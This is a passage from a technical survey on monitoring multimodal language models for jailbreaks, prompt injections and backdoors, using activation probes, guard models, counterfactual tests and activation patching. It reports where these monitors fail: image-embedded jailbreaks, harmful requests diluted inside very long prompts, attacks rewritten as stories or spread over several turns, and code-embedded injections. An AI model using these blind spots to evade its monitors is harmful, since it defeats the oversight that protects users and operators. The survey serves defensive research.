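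The method's weakness is that it depends on the model at least partly recognising the danger. When Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) retested it in *SALLIE*, with a threshold meant to keep false positives below 0.1%, it missed all the image-based jailbreaks. These came from FigStep, a collection that puts the harmful request into the picture as written text. Jiang and colleagues had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85 on images from the same collection. The two set-ups differ, but the contrast shows that a method with a respectable AUROC can still have very poor recall at a threshold strict enough for live traffic.

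### Harmful or merely unfamiliar

Another approach is to learn what harmless inputs look like and flag anything unusual. This needs no examples of attacks, but it confuses unfamiliar inputs with harmful ones. Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, using JailDAM, an earlier detector of this kind. When they added harmless images from new fields, such as medical scans, JailDAM's precision fell from 95% to 57%, while its recall hardly changed.

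Their solution is to measure how close an input is to known harmful examples as well as to harmless ones. A medical scan may be far from both groups, in which case the difference between the two distances is small and the detector lets it through. The method has three stages:

1. Using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with almost the same wording, find the layers whose states separate the two best. These were middle layers.
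2. Take the state at the last position and compress it to 256 numbers with a small network. The network's training pulls harmful and harmless examples apart.
3. Compare the resulting vector $z$ with stored examples of both kinds.

The nearest-neighbour form finds the 50th-nearest harmless example and the 50th-nearest harmful one, and subtracts the distances:

$$s(x) = \lVert z - z^{\text{harmless}}_{(50)} \rVert - \lVert z - z^{\text{harmful}}_{(50)} \rVert$$

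The other form summarises each training dataset $d$ by its mean $\mu_d$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma_d$, which describes how the examples spread out in each direction. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D_d(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu_d)^{\top} \Sigma_d^{-1} (z - \mu_d)}$$

which counts a deviation as large only if it is large compared with the dataset's usual spread in that direction. The score is the distance to the nearest harmless dataset minus the distance to the nearest harmful one.

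Hua and colleagues tested both forms on a type of attack they had left out of training. On LLaVA-1.6, the nearest-neighbour form caught 94% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, while the Mahalanobis form caught 97% and wrongly flagged 15%. HiddenDetect caught 80% and wrongly flagged 17%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from early 2025, both forms still caught at least 95% of harmful inputs but wrongly flagged 18% to 25% of harmless ones. The extra computation added 4.0% to 5.5% to the time LLaVA took to process the prompt.

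These false-positive rates are far too high for automatic blocking. Hua and colleagues note that an operator can choose a stricter threshold. The AUROC of 0.986 suggests that recall would still be useful, but they don't report how high it would be.

### How states change from layer to layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look at how the state changes between layers instead of at the state itself. Their idea is that ordinary processing moves in small, regular steps, while an attack causes a sudden jump. For each layer they compute the change $\delta_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$ at the last position and compare it with the mean $\mu_l$ and standard deviation $\sigma_l$ of the same change over 200 ordinary requests:

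$$s_l = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_l - \mu_l}{\sigma_l} \right\rVert$$

The method does the division separately for each number in the vector. It then combines the layers' scores into one using a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how neighbouring layers tend to deviate together. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the ordinary requests' scores, so the false-positive rate is about 10% by design.

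The detector covers three kinds of attack without any examples of them. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that someone plants during training and later sets off with a trigger. The detector cut their average success rate to between 0.7% and 4.2% on four models, excluding two of the 56 combinations tested. In those two, the compromised model misbehaved even without the trigger, and 77% of attacks got through. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that the model is processing. The detector caught all of them when the instruction was ordinary text, but only 43% on Llama 3 when it was code inside a question about code. Its detection rate for jailbreaks ranged from 62% to 100%.

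All four models date from 2024 and accept only text. Because the method learns only from ordinary requests, it may well have the same trouble as JailDAM with unfamiliar harmless inputs. An operator who calibrated it on holiday photographs would need to check how it handles medical scans.

### One detector for text and images

SALLIE, from Azov and colleagues at the software company Intuit, detects jailbreaks and prompt injections in both text and images. It stores the last-position states of about 65,000 labelled examples. When a new input arrives, it finds the $k$ most similar examples at each layer and calculates what fraction of them are malicious. It then averages these fractions over a range of layers $\mathcal{L}$:

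$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{\text{malicious examples among the } k \text{ nearest at layer } l}{k}$$

Unlike the contrastive method, SALLIE does not train a network to compress the states. The table compares several detectors on about 1,000 harmless and 1,550 malicious inputs. Azov and colleagues used separate data to set the thresholds of the first four detectors, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. GPT-4.1 mini is a general-purpose model that received only instructions for the task.

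| Detector | Text jailbreaks missed | Text injections missed | Image jailbreaks missed | Image injections missed | False positives, text | False positives, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 17% | 70% | 100% | 91% | 2% | 0% |
| Contrastive scoring, nearest-neighbour (Phi-3.5) | 17% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 32% | 9% |
| SALLIE (Phi-3.5) | 39% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE (Gemma 3) | 20% | 25% | 24% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
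| GPT-4.1 mini | 7% | 1% | 33% | 23% | 0% | 0.2% |

SALLIE on Phi-3.5 caught all 646 image attacks, but its false-positive rate on images was 11%, over a hundred times the target. Tuning had set the threshold at 0.06, so the detector flagged an image even if only about one in sixteen of its neighbours was malicious. This threshold worked on the tuning data but failed on new images. When the researchers kept the settings they had chosen for several models and tuned only the threshold, there were no false positives and the F1 score rose from 96% to 99%. The same method raised F1 on images from 68% to 98% for a small Gemma 4 model that had not been used to choose the settings, but F1 on text reached only 79%.

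The image results call for some caution because many of these attacks are written instructions shown in a picture. A detector can catch them by picking up the malicious text, which is a different ability from recognising that a harmless picture and a harmless question are dangerous together. The studies of HiddenDetect, contrastive scoring and SALLIE don't report separate results for this joint risk.

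### Changes in length and format

Google's work on Gemini gives the best evidence of how probes cope with inputs that differ from their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, mainly with short requests, and tested them on prompts that could run to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request sat before, after or among large amounts of harmless code. Their basic linear probe averages its score over all $n$ positions:

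$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j + b$$

The probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. This gap is expected because the probe averages scores across tokens, which dilutes a harmful request in a long prompt. For example, a request of 100 tokens that each score 10 raises the average of a 900,000-token prompt by about 0.001.

An attention probe, which learns to give some positions more weight than others, did little better on long prompts. Taking the highest score at any position solves the dilution problem, but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to set off a false alarm. The researchers prefer a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

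| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False positives, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Windows of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
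| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Other changes of format remained difficult for every probe. The window design missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 14% and 21% respectively. Overall error was lowest when the probe decided the clear cases and Flash decided the rest, fewer than a tenth of the total, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic has also combined probes with larger classifiers.

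Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. But every test set in the study is text, so it doesn't show how well they work on images or audio. Dilution could plausibly occur with those inputs too. Apertus 1.5 turns a modest-sized image into 1,024 tokens, so a 20-token question about it would make up only about 2% of the positions that an averaging probe averages.

### Whether probes can judge context

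Schwarz (2026) argues in *The Entanglement Wall* that probes trained on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests learn to detect risky subject matter but cannot reliably identify what the user wants done with it. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program may come from someone responding to a cyberattack, while a request to adapt the same program may come from an attacker, and the two requests use almost the same words. The correct verdict depends on the text, the user's intention and the circumstances, including whether the user has permission, but the probe has only the model's representation of the text.

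Schwarz built probes for five text models, mostly from 2024. The main probe's weights are the difference between the model's average internal state for harmful requests and its average for harmless ones. Schwarz set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the scores for harmful requests, aiming to catch 95% of them. This does not limit the false-positive rate. The main test used 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic and in similar wording.

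The probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 on ordinary test data but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. The harmful request still scored higher than its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold separated the two groups well. At the original thresholds, the probes flagged nearly all of the harmful requests and most of the legitimate ones. The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest, a standard set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so an operator who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

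| Probe | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate partners flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, broad training data | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Three other classifiers, same training data | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Two covariance-based probes, larger and more varied training data | 87–97% | 13–26% |

The covariance-based probes in the last row account for how states normally vary, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. They did much better without having seen any of the pairs, but their recall dropped to 56–91% on three further sets of pairs.

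Schwarz's own experiments provide the most direct evidence against the argument. Probes trained on some of the pairs and tested on others reached AUROCs of 0.98 or more, and reached 0.93 to 0.98 on separately collected pairs. The states therefore contain information that distinguishes the harmful requests from the legitimate ones, but probes trained on broad data do not learn to use it. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because a classifier that used only the words in the requests reached 0.95 after the same training. Some of the probes' success may come from wording that happens to differ between the two halves of the pairs.

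Google's results support the same conclusion. Its window probe flagged only 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and it missed 8.6% of short attacks. The questions were not matched one to one with attacks, which probably made the test easier.

Better training can't supply facts absent from the input. A user who claims to be authorised may be lying, and neither a probe nor a guard model that reads the same text can check. Schwarz suggests that systems should base such decisions on verified information about users and their permissions, which seems right for any monitor that sees only the request.

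### What probes miss

Probes often fail on kinds of attack that were absent from their training data. Both contrastive detectors from Hua and colleagues failed on conversations that became harmful gradually, but detection improved sharply after the researchers added five to ten examples to the training data. Average results can hide such gaps. On Gemma 3, SALLIE caught 99% of the image-based prompt injections from one source and none of the 140 from another.

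A probe can also learn the wrong cue. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to detect screenshots containing a banner with malicious instructions, using a model that operates websites. The probe distinguished these from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then replaced the instructions with gibberish and kept the banner's size, position and colour. They could not show that the probe told the two kinds of banner apart better than chance. The original score could therefore have come from detecting the banner rather than its instructions, although 20 screenshots of each kind are too few to prove that the probe ignored the text. Probes that do well on one benchmark often do worse on another for similar reasons.

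Changes to the model can also make a probe unreliable, since its weights and threshold are fitted to the states of one version. Two papers from 2026, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study this problem. It is sensible to recalibrate and retest a probe whenever the developer fine-tunes or compresses the model.

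Finally, a probe needs access to the model's internal states. Google can use probes on Gemini, but a company that can reach Gemini or another closed model only through its public interface cannot. Azov and colleagues suggest running the input through an open model and probing that model, but they haven't tested this. Running a second model would remove most of the cost advantage, and the open model might process the input differently. Hua and colleagues found that simple classifiers using the states of FLAVA, a separate and older image-text model, reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 on attacks where probes on the protected model reached 0.98. A modern open model would probably do better than FLAVA, but for now most customers of closed models have to rely on guard models or on whatever probes the developer runs.

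## Tests that change one modality at a time

A guard model or a probe can score well on a test of joint risk without using both the picture and the text, if one of them is enough to predict the labels. Counterfactual tests can reveal this by changing only the picture or only the text. The original and the changed version form a counterfactual pair.

### Removing, replacing and swapping

To test a monitor with the photograph of spoiled food and the question of how to serve it, a tester can remove the photograph or replace it with either a plain grey image or a photograph of fresh food. Only the original combination is dangerous, so a monitor that assesses the image and text together should flag the original and pass the other three versions. If it flags the question next to a grey image, it is reacting to the wording. The tester can also keep the photograph and change the question, for example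 to a request for a description.

Removing an image takes away the information it carried, so a drop in accuracy shows that the test needs the image. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of everyday safety questions, keeps the content of each image out of the text. Models did worse on it without the images, especially on the unsafe cases. Replacing the missing images with captions didn't help two of the three models and helped the third only slightly, probably because the danger often lay in small details that captions leave out.

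A tester can also rewrite the image's content as text, which keeps the information and changes only the modality. *MSTS* (2025) did this with 400 prompts. MiniCPM-2.6, a small model from 2024, responded unsafely to 7.3% of the prompts with images and 2.5% of the text-only versions. GPT-4o responded unsafely to 1.0% in either form.

A neutral replacement should match the original in everything except content. For *Omni-UBench*, Wang and colleagues made blanked cases that matched the originals in image size, recording length and number of text tokens. Zhang and colleagues discovered by accident that length matters because it affects rounding in low-precision arithmetic. Removing the request seemed to change Qwen3-VL's internal states at the image positions, which causal masking should make impossible. Adding meaningless filler changed the states even more, so the cause was the length of the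 input. Once every version had the same length, the difference was exactly zero.

### Sensitivity and usefulness

Changing an input nearly always changes a monitor's score, but that doesn't show that the input makes the monitor more accurate. For example, if a monitor raised its risk score slightly for every question mark, changes to the text would change its scores and flip some of its verdicts without making them more accurate.

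Zhang and colleagues measured sensitivity and usefulness separately, using linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, a smaller open model. For sensitivity, they trained a probe on images paired with their requests, froze its weights, and replaced or swapped the requests. On two public benchmarks, the probe's scores moved by 0.26 to 1.86 standard deviations, and 6.3% to 32.2% of its verdicts flipped.

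For usefulness, they trained a new probe on the same images with a placeholder instead of the request, and compared the two:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{image and request}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{image and placeholder})$$

Training a new probe matters because a frozen one may fail just because the changed input differs from its training data. On unseen images, $\Delta$ was zero or negative in 12 of 16 comparisons, and at most 0.017 in the other four. The requests changed many verdicts without noticeably improving the ranking.

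A probe can also be accurate while hardly reacting to a modality that should matter. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, trained a probe on Qwen3.5-9B to recognise implicit toxicity, their term for harm that arises from an image and a text together. The probe classified 88% of cases correctly. But on the implicitly toxic cases, it gave that class an average probability of 0.812 with the image and 0.824 without it, so it was evidently relying on the text. On LlavaGuard, an image guard, a readout designed to isolate the interaction between the two inputs fell from 0.862 to 0.017 when the image was removed.

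### Labels that follow the image

The requests were of so little use to the probes because of how the benchmarks assign their labels. Write $Y$ for the label, $V$ for the image and $U$ for the user's request. Zhang and colleagues argue that a benchmark can test joint risk only if it meets two conditions:

$$I(Y; V \mid U) > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(Y; U \mid V) > 0$$

Here $I(Y; V \mid U)$ is conditional mutual information, the amount that the image reveals about the label to someone who already has the request. It is zero if the image adds no information about the label, and $I(Y; U \mid V)$ is likewise zero if the request adds none. Both are positive in the food example, since whether a serving request is dangerous depends on the photograph, and whether the spoiled food is a problem depends on the request. These conditions describe only the labels. A benchmark can meet them and still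 be open to other shortcuts, and they don't show how any model behaves.

To check whether the request matters, the researchers calculated how uncertain the label remains for someone who has the image:

$$\hat{H}(Y \mid V) = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\, H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Image $i$ appears in $n_i$ of the $N$ cases, and $p_i$ is the share of those cases labelled "unsafe". An image with the "unsafe" label in half of its cases contributes one bit of uncertainty, and an image with the same label in every case contributes none. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on coarse colour statistics of the images.

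| Benchmark | Cases | Images | Images with several requests | Uncertainty given the image (bits) | AUROC from colour statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 1,788 | 1,751 | 29 | 0.00 | 0.593 |
| MSSBench | 1,200 | 578 | 578 | 0.00 | 0.586 |
| MOSSBench, type 2 | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.895 |
| VLGuard | 1,558 | 999 | 557 | 0.716 | 0.989 |
| MMSafeAware | 1,452 | 445 | 236 | 0.045 | 1.000 |

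Zhang and colleagues conclude that all five benchmarks contain a shortcut that uses only the image. The evidence is clearest for MSSBench, where every image appears with several requests and always keeps the same label. The zero for VSCBench is weak evidence because almost all of its images appear only once. But probes without access to the request still ranked unseen images from these two benchmarks with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90.

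The VLGuard figures are hard to reconcile. With 0.716 bits of uncertainty left, the best possible rule based on the image alone has an AUROC of 0.721, so the 0.989 figure presumably comes from a different selection of cases.

VSCBench and MSSBench pair the same request with a safe scene and a dangerous one, so a system has to recognise the danger in the picture to do well. That is a useful ability, but the benchmarks don't test whether the system also takes the request into account. A monitor that flagged every hazardous scene would do well on them, yet it would block people who only wanted the scene described.

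### Cues in the image files

A system might score well on a safety benchmark without recognising the danger. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) independently audited six benchmarks and found that image size is often enough to predict the label in the chat part of MSSBench. The rule "unsafe if the longest side is over 640 pixels" labels 82.3% of the 1,200 cases correctly. The safe pictures come from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, while the unsafe ones come from the web and tend to be larger. Choosing the cut-off on one half of the data gave 640 pixels in 197 of 200 random splits, so the cut-off isn't a chance result of trying many values.

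This finding is consistent with the weak result for colour statistics. Barrios and Barrios also trained classifiers on tiny thumbnails, but these classifiers reached only 54.0% and 55.5% accuracy, while one that used only the images' dimensions reached 79.7%. The safe and unsafe images look similar at a coarse level but differ in size.

The auditors compared the rule with seven commercial models, which they ran with low reasoning effort. They also created a corrected set of 88 pairs in which the two images have similar sizes.

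| Model or rule | Accuracy, all 1,200 cases | Accuracy, corrected set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 50.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 66.5% |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule on the full set. The models don't seem to have used image size. Five of them showed no clear loss of accuracy on the 212 cases where the rule fails, and padding every image to the same size barely affected the two open models that ranked the cases best. But the original score can't distinguish a model that understands the scenes from a classifier that uses image size. The corrected set is better but small, and the two sources may still differ in photographic style.

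Merging benchmarks can create a similar cue. Barrios and Barrios examined a merged set of cases from MOSSBench and *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, where all the cases from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* are unsafe. Most of the models they tested rated those cases as safer than the unsafe cases from MOSSBench, so a model's score on the merged set depends partly on how it responds to which benchmark a case came from.

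### Labels that follow the request

If a test uses each image twice, once with a harmless request and once with a harmful one, the image can't give away the label. Zhang and colleagues found 198 photographs in MOSSBench that are paired with both kinds of request. On these pairs, a probe that has only the image must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Probes with both inputs did far better, with an AUROC of 0.9390 on Qwen3-VL-8B.

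The researchers then replaced every photograph with a grey canvas of the same size and trained a new probe. It reached 0.9645, higher than the probe with both inputs. On SmolVLM2, the text-only probe reached 0.9360, compared with 0.9066 for the probe with both. The harmful and harmless requests differed enough in phrasing and in what they referred to that the probes could separate them without alarming words such as the names of weapons. On the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 hazard-related words, the text-only probes still reached 0.976 and 0.973.

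Barrios and Barrios found the same weakness in HoliSafe, although the part they tested was designed for joint risk. Without the images, the best of 14 open models still distinguished unsafe cases from the rest with an AUROC of 0.914, and seven of the models did better than they had with the images. Even when people judge every request harmless, the requests in unsafe combinations can still be worded differently from the others.

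In 150 pairs of MSSBench's simulated household scenes, a safe and an unsafe scene come with the same request, so the text can't help a model tell them apart. The 14 models' AUROCs on these pairs ranged from 0.465 to 0.598, close to chance. Where the requests differed, 12 of the models scored between 0.657 and 0.822, and 10 of the 14 did better when given only the text.

Developers often test for text shortcuts by running an existing model on the benchmark with its images removed. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this isn't enough, because it misses patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark itself. The paper proposes dividing the test set into several parts, training a classifier on the text of all but one, and predicting the labels of the part left out. Repeating this for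 each part gives a score for the whole benchmark and identifies the questions that are easiest to guess. The grey-canvas probe was likewise trained on some of the pairs and tested on others.

### A control that requires both inputs

To block both kinds of shortcut, Zhang and colleagues built groups of four cases from MSSBench. In each group, a safe scene and a hazardous scene each appear once with a request to act and once with a request to describe the picture.

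| | Request to act | Request to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous scene | Unsafe | Harmless |
| Safe scene | Harmless | Harmless |

There are 600 groups, with 578 images in total. The requests to act come from the benchmark, and the requests to describe come from a fixed list of eight. The main measure is how often a probe gives the unsafe case the highest score in its group.

A rule that uses only the request can't exceed 0.5 on this measure. It gives the request to act the same score whether the scene is hazardous or safe, so the unsafe case always ties with a harmless one. At best the two tie for first place, and random tie-breaking ranks the unsafe case first half the time. A rule that uses only the image has the same limit because it gives the hazardous scene the same score with either request.

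The pooled AUROC, which compares unsafe and harmless cases across all groups, has a higher limit. For a rule that reads only the request, a third of the harmless cases use exactly the same requests as the unsafe ones, so the two sets have identical scores and the rule wins half of those comparisons, with ties counted as half. It can win every comparison with the remaining two-thirds. Its AUROC is therefore at most

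$$\frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{3} \cdot 1 = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.833$$

The same calculation applies to a rule that reads only the image, with descriptions of hazardous scenes replacing requests to act in safe scenes. A rule that ignores one modality can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.83 here, a score that would look respectable in most papers.

The table gives the share of groups in which each probe ranked the unsafe case first. For the joined probe, the researchers ran the model once on the image with a neutral request and once on the request with a neutral image, then concatenated the two internal states.

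| Probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.468 | 0.433 |
| Request only | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Encoded separately, then joined | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| Processed together | 0.958 | 0.930 |
| Encoded separately, then joined, last layer | 0.859 | 0.803 |
| Processed together, last layer | 0.831 | 0.556 |

The first four rows are for a layer about a third of the way through each model. The probes with both inputs score far above the limit of 0.5, so the internal states contain information about both the scene and the request. This information is easier to read at this layer than in the last layer, where the joint probe on SmolVLM2 scores barely above the limit.

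The control still has two weak points. With the scene fixed, the joint probe on Qwen3-VL-8B perfectly separated requests to act from requests to describe, but this may have been easy because there were only eight descriptions to recognise. A test with new descriptions would address this, but the researchers didn't run one. The second problem is harder to fix. The scenes come from MSSBench, so the probe may have distinguished COCO photographs from web images instead of safe scenes from hazardous ones. Giving all the images the same size would remove the size cue but not a difference in style, which may remain even in the corrected set from Barrios and Barrios.

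### What the joined probe leaves open

The joined probe did nearly as well as the joint one even though the model never processed the picture and the request together. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, explain how this is possible. A linear probe on two states placed end to end computes

$$s = w_V \cdot h_V + w_U \cdot h_U + b$$

which is one score for the image plus one score for the request. Such a rule is additive, meaning that the contribution of the image doesn't depend on the request. But an additive rule is enough for the four-way control. Give a hazardous scene one point and a request to act one point, and the unsafe case has two points while the others have one or none.

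The control therefore rules out monitors that read only one modality, but it can't show that a model has combined the two. The joint probe's lead was 2.8 percentage points on Qwen3-VL-8B, which is within the margin of error, and 7.1 points on SmolVLM2. That lead might come from an interaction between the modalities, or from the scene or the request being easier to read when the inputs are processed together. The joined probe's success also doesn't show that the model fails to combine the modalities.

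Hessel and Lee offer a more direct test for interaction. They run a model on every pairing of $N$ texts and $N$ images, including mismatched ones, and compute the closest additive approximation to its scores:

$$\hat{f}(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

If accuracy drops, the model was using the interaction. VQA 2.0 is a set of questions about pictures, balanced to require both inputs. The accuracy of LXMERT, a 2019 model, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on this set. On several tasks without this balancing, accuracy hardly changed, even for models capable of using interactions.

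This test wouldn't help with the four-way control, though. If a perfect monitor scored the unsafe case 1 and the other three 0, the additive scores within the group would be 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, so the unsafe case would still rank first.

A stricter control would need cases in which neither input is riskier by itself. For example, a photograph could show a blood sugar meter with a very low or very high reading, and the user could ask about giving the person insulin or a sugary drink. Insulin is dangerous when the reading is low, and the sugary drink is harmful when it is high. An additive rule can't rank both harmful combinations above both of the others, because the two harmful combinations contain the same readings and requests as the other two and so have the same total score.

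### Right ranking, wrong label

Counterfactual pairs can also show whether a model that detects the more dangerous case acts on the difference. In an example from Barrios and Barrios, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. In one picture the user is above a rail yard, and in the other on the track. Qwen3.5-2B raised its probability of "unsafe" from 8.5% to 26.9% for the picture on the track, but this was still below 50%, so it labelled both scenes safe. When the researchers simply asked the user's question, the model gave camera settings and didn't mention the track.

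Across 600 pairs from MSSBench, Qwen3.5-2B scored the unsafe scene higher in 88.0% but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. Those two figures aren't directly comparable, since random scores would order half of the pairs correctly but label both scenes correctly in at most about a quarter. The researchers therefore compare the ranking rate $R$ with $A$, the share of individual scenes that the model labels correctly, and divide the difference into three parts:

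$$R - A = (A^* - A) + (\text{AUROC} - A^*) + (R - \text{AUROC})$$

$A^*$ is the accuracy with the best single threshold. For Qwen3.5-2B, $R - A$ was 18.2 points. A better threshold would recover 9.3 of them. Another 6.9 points were lost because the scores of safe and unsafe scenes overlap, so no single threshold can separate them. The remaining 2.1 points, which are within the margin of error, reflect an order that holds within pairs but not across situations.

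The models' ordinary answers distinguished unsafe scenes from safe ones less well than their labels did. On 150 of the pairs, Qwen3.5-2B mentioned some risk in 55% of its answers about unsafe scenes and 45% of those about safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B, another small model, mentioned risk in about a quarter of its answers for each type of scene. Yet both models' scores were higher for the unsafe scene in at least 92% of these pairs. Part of the difference may be due to the prompts, since the one used for the scores asked about safety and the one used for the answers did not. All 14 open models in the study have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

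### New images, new benchmarks and speed

Zhang and colleagues also tested probes as monitors on VSCBench and MSSBench. The probes read only the image positions, because the request had added almost nothing on these benchmarks. The results therefore show how well a probe that needs little compute detects hazardous scenes rather than joint risk.

The probe's recall on Qwen3-VL-8B depended heavily on how the researchers divided the data between training and testing. When they divided MSSBench by the text of the request, 58.5% of the cases shared an image with another part of the data. The probe then detected 88.0% of the unsafe cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. When they kept each image in only one part, recall fell to 29.9%. The probe had mostly been recognising photographs from training. When images were shared, even a lookup table based only on file size in bytes could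 recover all the labels.

The probe's main advantage is speed. It added 0.234 milliseconds per request on Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 95.82 milliseconds for a separate safety pass, in which the same model processes the input again with instructions to assess its safety. Reusing the stored computation for the image cut the safety pass to 45.27 milliseconds. Whether the extra time was worth it depended on the model:

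| Model and benchmark | Recall, probe | Recall, safety pass |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSCBench | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSSBench | 29.9% | 55.8% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, VSCBench | 34.9% | 10.1% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, MSSBench | 40.3% | 26.0% |

These figures are for unseen images, with false-positive rates between 2.2% and 6.7%. Using the two monitors together didn't help much. Requiring both to flag a case cut false positives to about 1% or less, but recall was lower than with the probe alone. Running the safety pass on everything the probe hadn't flagged meant checking over 90% of the traffic twice, and recall was still lower than with the better monitor alone.

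Probes trained on one benchmark performed poorly on the other, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67. With the original threshold, those trained on MSSBench flagged more than half of the harmless cases in VSCBench, and up to 79.5%. Resetting the threshold with harmless examples from the new benchmark brought false positives back to about 5%, but average recall was then only 6% to 14%. A new threshold doesn't change how a probe ranks cases, so an operator who wants to use one on different traffic will probably need to retrain it on labelled examples from that traffic.

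## Tests that change the model's internal states

Activation patching changes a model's internal states directly. It helps locate where in the model a verdict's dependence on an input arises, since changing the input alone shows only whether that dependence exists. It also helps determine whether the model uses the information a probe finds in a state, because the probe shows only that the information is there. Patching needs access to the model's internals and many runs, so it is a method for testing a model before use.

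### Activation patching step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the method as copying states from one run of a model into another and observing how the output changes. A tester could apply it to a counterfactual pair made up of a photograph of fresh food and one of spoiled food, both with a request to serve the dish:

1. Run the model on the fresh food, ask whether the combination is safe, and save the internal states and the probability of "safe".
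2. Do the same with the spoiled food.
3. Run the spoiled food again, but at one layer replace the states at chosen positions with those saved from the fresh food. The later layers then run as usual.
4. Measure how far the probability of "safe" has moved towards its value for the fresh food.
5. Repeat this for other layers and positions.

The result is usually a normalised recovery score:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

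Each $P$ is the probability that the model answers "safe". Suppose it is 0.90 for the fresh food, 0.20 for the spoiled food and 0.69 after patching. The recovery is then $(0.69 - 0.20)/(0.90 - 0.20) = 0.7$, so the copied states moved the probability 70% of the way from the spoiled-food value to the fresh-food value. A score of 0 means that patching had no effect, and a score above 1 means that it raised the probability above the fresh-food value.

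Copying in both directions is worth doing because the results can differ. Suppose either of two states is enough to make the verdict "unsafe". Copying one of them from the safe run into the unsafe run changes nothing, because the other still produces the verdict, but copying one from the unsafe run into the safe run does change the verdict. If the verdict needs both states, the first copy changes it and the second doesn't.

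Probabilities can also make a gradual change look sudden. If the two unpatched runs have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, a patch that moves the model's underlying score 30% of the way gives a recovery of 0.06, while one that moves it 70% of the way gives 0.94. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to measure the difference between the two answers' raw scores. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) also found that the choice of measure can change which parts of a model seem important.

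### From the changed input to the last token

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used patching to study joint risk. Their dataset, SSU-Bench (October 2026), has 57 pairs in which one word of the request changes and 60 in which part of the image changes. In one text pair, the user asks whether the object in a photograph can put out a wood fire in one request and a petrol fire in the other. In one image pair, the traffic light changes while the user's question, whether to cross, stays the same.

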